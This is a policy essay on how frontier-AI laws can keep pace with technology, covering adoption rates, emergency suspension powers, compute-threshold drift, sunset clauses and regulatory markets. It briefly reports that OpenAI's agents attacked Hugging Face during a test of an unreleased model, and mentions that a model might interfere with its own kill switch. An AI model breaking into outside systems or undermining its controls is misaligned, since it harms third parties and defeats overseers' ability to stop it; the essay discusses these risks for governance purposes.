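
### Use

Use has grown far more slowly than capability. The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace it would reach about 27 percent after 18 months, or 1.5 times the starting share. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 500 million to 1.2 billion in 18 months. That is unusually fast for a consumer product, but it is only a 2.4-fold increase, or one doubling about every 14 months.

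The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this kind of gap. After a model improves, developers still have to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. A better model doesn't make those steps much shorter. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the factory floor. Hospitals and banks move even more slowly because mistakes there have serious consequences and regulators already watch them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to control who has powerful models.

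This argument is fairly convincing for rules on the people who use AI. The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's law mainly concern employers, lenders and others making decisions about people. If the American survey is representative, an 18-month delay means roughly 50% more firms to supervise, which a government can plan for. But the survey counts a firm with one chatbot the same as a firm with a thousand agents, so the work of supervision could grow faster than the number of firms.

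Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that AI is not a "normal technology" that ordinary legal methods can handle. She points out that regulators can buy and crash-test a car, or put a drug through a trial, but most of the knowledge about frontier models stays inside the companies that build them. Slow adoption by customers does little to give regulators that knowledge.

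It also doesn't protect against what happens inside those companies, where a new model can be in use within days. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, though that share doesn't show who made the important decisions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model, so the harm occurred without any customer adopting it. In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. Common Dreams reported that Dario Amodei's proposals of 30 November include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally.

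Anthropic has also slowed down a little voluntarily. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, according to InfoCom. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow by about 27 percent in six weeks. It would grow by 8 percent during the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try before using a new model in research, and by 41 to 67 percent during the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Whether a wait helps depends on having specific work to do in that time. Anthropic seems to have some, since it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100.

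### Powers that start at once

Representative Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An emergency power is the quickest way for legislators to try to make a law adaptable, because it lets an official act on a danger before anyone has written a detailed rule about it.

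The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The secretary could issue a provisional order earlier, on a preliminary finding. Covering internal use is an advantage over the AI Kill Switch Act, which applies only to systems that companies offer to others.

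But an official can't stop an attack that nobody has reported. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident and the government 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Those periods are short by Washington's standards but much longer than the three-day attack. An order also can't recall weights that someone has already copied, and it may not work on a model that can interfere with its own controls. Wiblin notes that California's recommendations address the last problem by requiring kill switches that a company's own AI systems can't compromise.

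Governments that lack a power designed for the situation may improvise one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI criticized the federal government for scrambling to respond to a frontier model, using legally questionable powers and giving the affected company no due process. He saw this as a reason to legislate soon.

Anthropic's draft bill would add due process by requiring a judge's order. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then go to court, according to CNA. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would, after all, forbid every other federal department and official to suspend a model. A few days in court are short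 compared with a four-month doubling time, but an attack could easily be over sooner. This is a good reason to let an order take effect before the hearing, as California's governor has proposed.

Hadfield suggests a less dramatic way to take a model off the market. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered one, much as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work. Suspending a registration would quickly end legal sales of the model, without an inspector having to visit anyone. Developers would also have a commercial reason to register. But the system depends on buyers, so it would do little about a model that its developer uses only in-house. Hadfield leaves open how far to check registration when a business runs a model only for its own purposes.

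### How a computing threshold drifts

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft of the Great American AI Act with laws in California, New York and Illinois. All three state laws use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, as did the draft. That threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it stays the same as training methods improve.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Suppose that in January 2026 a model needed exactly 10^26 operations before it could give serious help with a biological weapon, and that this rate continues:

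| Date | Operations needed for the same ability | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 10^26 | 100% |
| September 2026 | 5 × 10^25 | 50% |
| January 2028 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 12.5% |
| January 2030 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6% |

By the time audits start in Illinois in January 2028, a developer could build the same dangerous model with an eighth of the computation and stay well below the threshold. That fraction is rough because Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed halves every 5 to 14 months or so, which puts the share still needed between about 4 and 30 percent.

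Other changes in method don't show up in the training total. A developer can run a finished model for longer on each problem, or have it try each problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. Both use more computation, but only after training. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers. The small model gains some of the large one's skill, but the law might count only the operations used to train the small one.

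The leading companies will still be covered, because they keep training larger models and the state laws apply to any developer that has ever crossed the threshold. Drift mostly exempts newcomers who match older frontier models without crossing it. It also exempts a leading company's smaller models from California's reporting requirement, which applies only to new models that themselves exceed the threshold.

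The obvious fix is to make the threshold adjustable. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough, which covers some models that counting operations would miss. In the United States, a bill to ban superintelligence would have a new secretary of AI adjust its 10^25 threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. California's SB 53 is weaker on this point because only the legislature can update its definitions, though a state department must recommend updates each year.

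Adjustment fails if the agency is slow. With an eight-month halving time, a threshold a year out of date is wrong by a factor of nearly three. NIH took thirty months to first revise its gene research guidelines, and a threshold that far out of date would be off by a factor of 13. An agency can also raise a threshold under pressure from companies, with much less publicity than a repeal would attract.

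Two of the FRONTIER Act's three tiers use money instead of computing power as the threshold. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a "large" developer has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Spending is a better guide to which companies are trying to reach the frontier, whatever methods they use, but it would be even more likely than a computing threshold to miss a company that imitates frontier models cheaply.

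The exact threshold matters less for Hadfield's registry, which has a different purpose. In 2023, she and two colleagues proposed setting it just above GPT-4, the largest model then available, and adjusting it as the technology advanced. They meant it to mark the limit of the government's knowledge and did not claim that danger starts there. Developers of models above the threshold would confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to pass any test. If the threshold is somewhat wrong, the government collects a few reports it didn't need or misses a few it would have liked.

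### Review dates and sunset clauses

Legislators can set a date on which they must revisit a rule, instead of letting an agency update it. The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, would set up a federal testing programme and require a detailed recommendation to Congress for permanent oversight within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* lists licensing and a new agency among the options. But Congress could choose not to act on the recommendation. The Warnock committee recommended a licensing authority for embryo research in 1984, and Parliament took six years to create one.

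A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law ends if they do nothing. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in "Temporary Legislation" (2007) that such laws suit newly recognized risks. Legislators can act early on poor information, watch what happens, and commit only when they know more. But they then have to do the work again, and every interest group gets another chance to lobby. Sofia Ranchordás, who has written at length on sunset clauses and experimental laws, stresses that somebody has to evaluate the law properly before it expires. Otherwise legislators rush the vote without having learned anything from the law.

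Congress put expiry dates on some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It renewed them repeatedly, then let three lapse in 2020 when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree. The Federal Radio Commission survived its expiry dates in the 1920s largely because the industry feared a return to radio interference. AI developers have no such fear of a safety law expiring, so a simple sunset clause would give them an easy way to end it.

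The June draft of the Great American AI Act instead set preemption to expire after three years unless Congress voted to extend it. This had the advantage that delay in Congress would have given the states their powers back. But three years is nine doublings at the four-month pace, a long time to keep states from acting if the federal rules turned out to be weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

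The interval between reviews matters in the same way. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed charters for AI companies that would need reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charter fees would fund the authority that issued most of the charters, so the plan does well on funding and staffing. Reapproval also puts the burden on the company, which would lose its right to operate if nobody renewed its charter. But ten years would be 30 doublings, and no one in 2027 could sensibly say what a company should have to promise for 2037.

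The bill to ban superintelligence would change the default most. It would pause advanced AI development until the new department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, The Standard reported. Government delay would then burden companies, whereas the EU's postponements burdened the public. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to want the department staffed quickly. But an administration could prolong the pause indefinitely by not hiring anyone, and rivals abroad would continue development. The bill would also bar modifying or fine-tuning covered systems during the pause, so a company might be unable to fix a newly found flaw in a released model.

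### Rules about process

A law can remain applicable as technology changes if it regulates how companies manage risk but leaves the technical methods to them. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks, so their engineers can replace an obsolete test without new legislation.

That flexibility also lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield calls this a democratic deficit and links it to a technical one. Requiring companies to write and follow their own plans can work for food safety, because people know what contaminates food and how to test for it. There is no comparable science for frontier models, so even an honest developer may not know whether its plan is adequate, and officials will find it hard to call a plan inadequate.

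Auditors could help if they judged whether a company's plan is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a federal draft under which auditors would do both every six months. They would still need a standard for adequacy. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would also grow nearly threefold between audits.

New York City has shown how a process rule can fail. Since 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from only 18. The law lets each employer decide whether its tool influences hiring enough to be covered, so the researchers could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or had decided it did not apply to them. Frontier AI developers are far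 fewer and easier to identify, so widespread evasion should be harder.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to give technical decisions to someone other than the companies. They call it a regulatory market. It resembles Ball's plan for competing private certifiers, except that developers would have to take part:

1. The government sets an outcome. For biological weapons, it might be that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build one than existing tools other than AI do.
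2. The government licenses several private regulators whose methods achieve that outcome, and they compete to sign up developers as clients.
3. Each developer must hire one of the licensed regulators and follow its requirements. A developer in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government.
4. The government keeps checking the regulators and suspends or cancels the licence of any that fail.

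The competition is meant to speed up regulation. Officials can't invent new ways to test AI as fast as companies invent new AI, and their budgets depend on politics. A private regulator could raise capital, pay for research and sell a better test as soon as it had one. The government would only need to judge results, which Hadfield thinks is easier than choosing the right method. Her closest existing model is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. But FINRA has no competitors, and some critics think it has come to behave like a government agency.

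California's SB 813, with its independent organizations to assess AI, is the closest thing in law to Hadfield's plan. But it lacks the plan's most important part, because developers apparently face no penalty for staying out.

Private regulators, which Hadfield calls regulatory service providers (RSPs), have a reason to be lenient because they want customers, as Ball's certifiers do. Hadfield accepts this but replies that an RSP would lose all its customers if the government found that it had failed, so capture is probably no more likely than with a public agency and may be less likely. She acknowledges that the model "rests entirely on the capacity of government to regulate RSPs effectively."

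A government can judge a regulator by its results when harms are common. If a regulator certifies self-driving cars that crash too often, the accident figures will soon show it. Rare catastrophes are harder to judge this way. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and a lax regulator's clients have a 3 percent chance. After five years the strict one has a 95 percent chance of a clean record, and the lax one still has an 86 percent chance. The government could hardly tell them apart before a disaster happened. It would have to examine their methods instead, so it would still need plenty of technical expertise of its own. Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement before 2008. They were federally registered, competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

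The frontier AI industry may also be too small for this kind of competition. With about five leading developers and three private regulators, at least one regulator would have a single client, and losing that client would put it out of business. Officials might also hesitate to cancel a regulator's licence, because its clients would have no regulator until another could take them on. A regulatory market looks more promising for the thousands of companies that build products on these models, because their accidents are frequent enough to measure and slower adoption leaves time to set up the licences.
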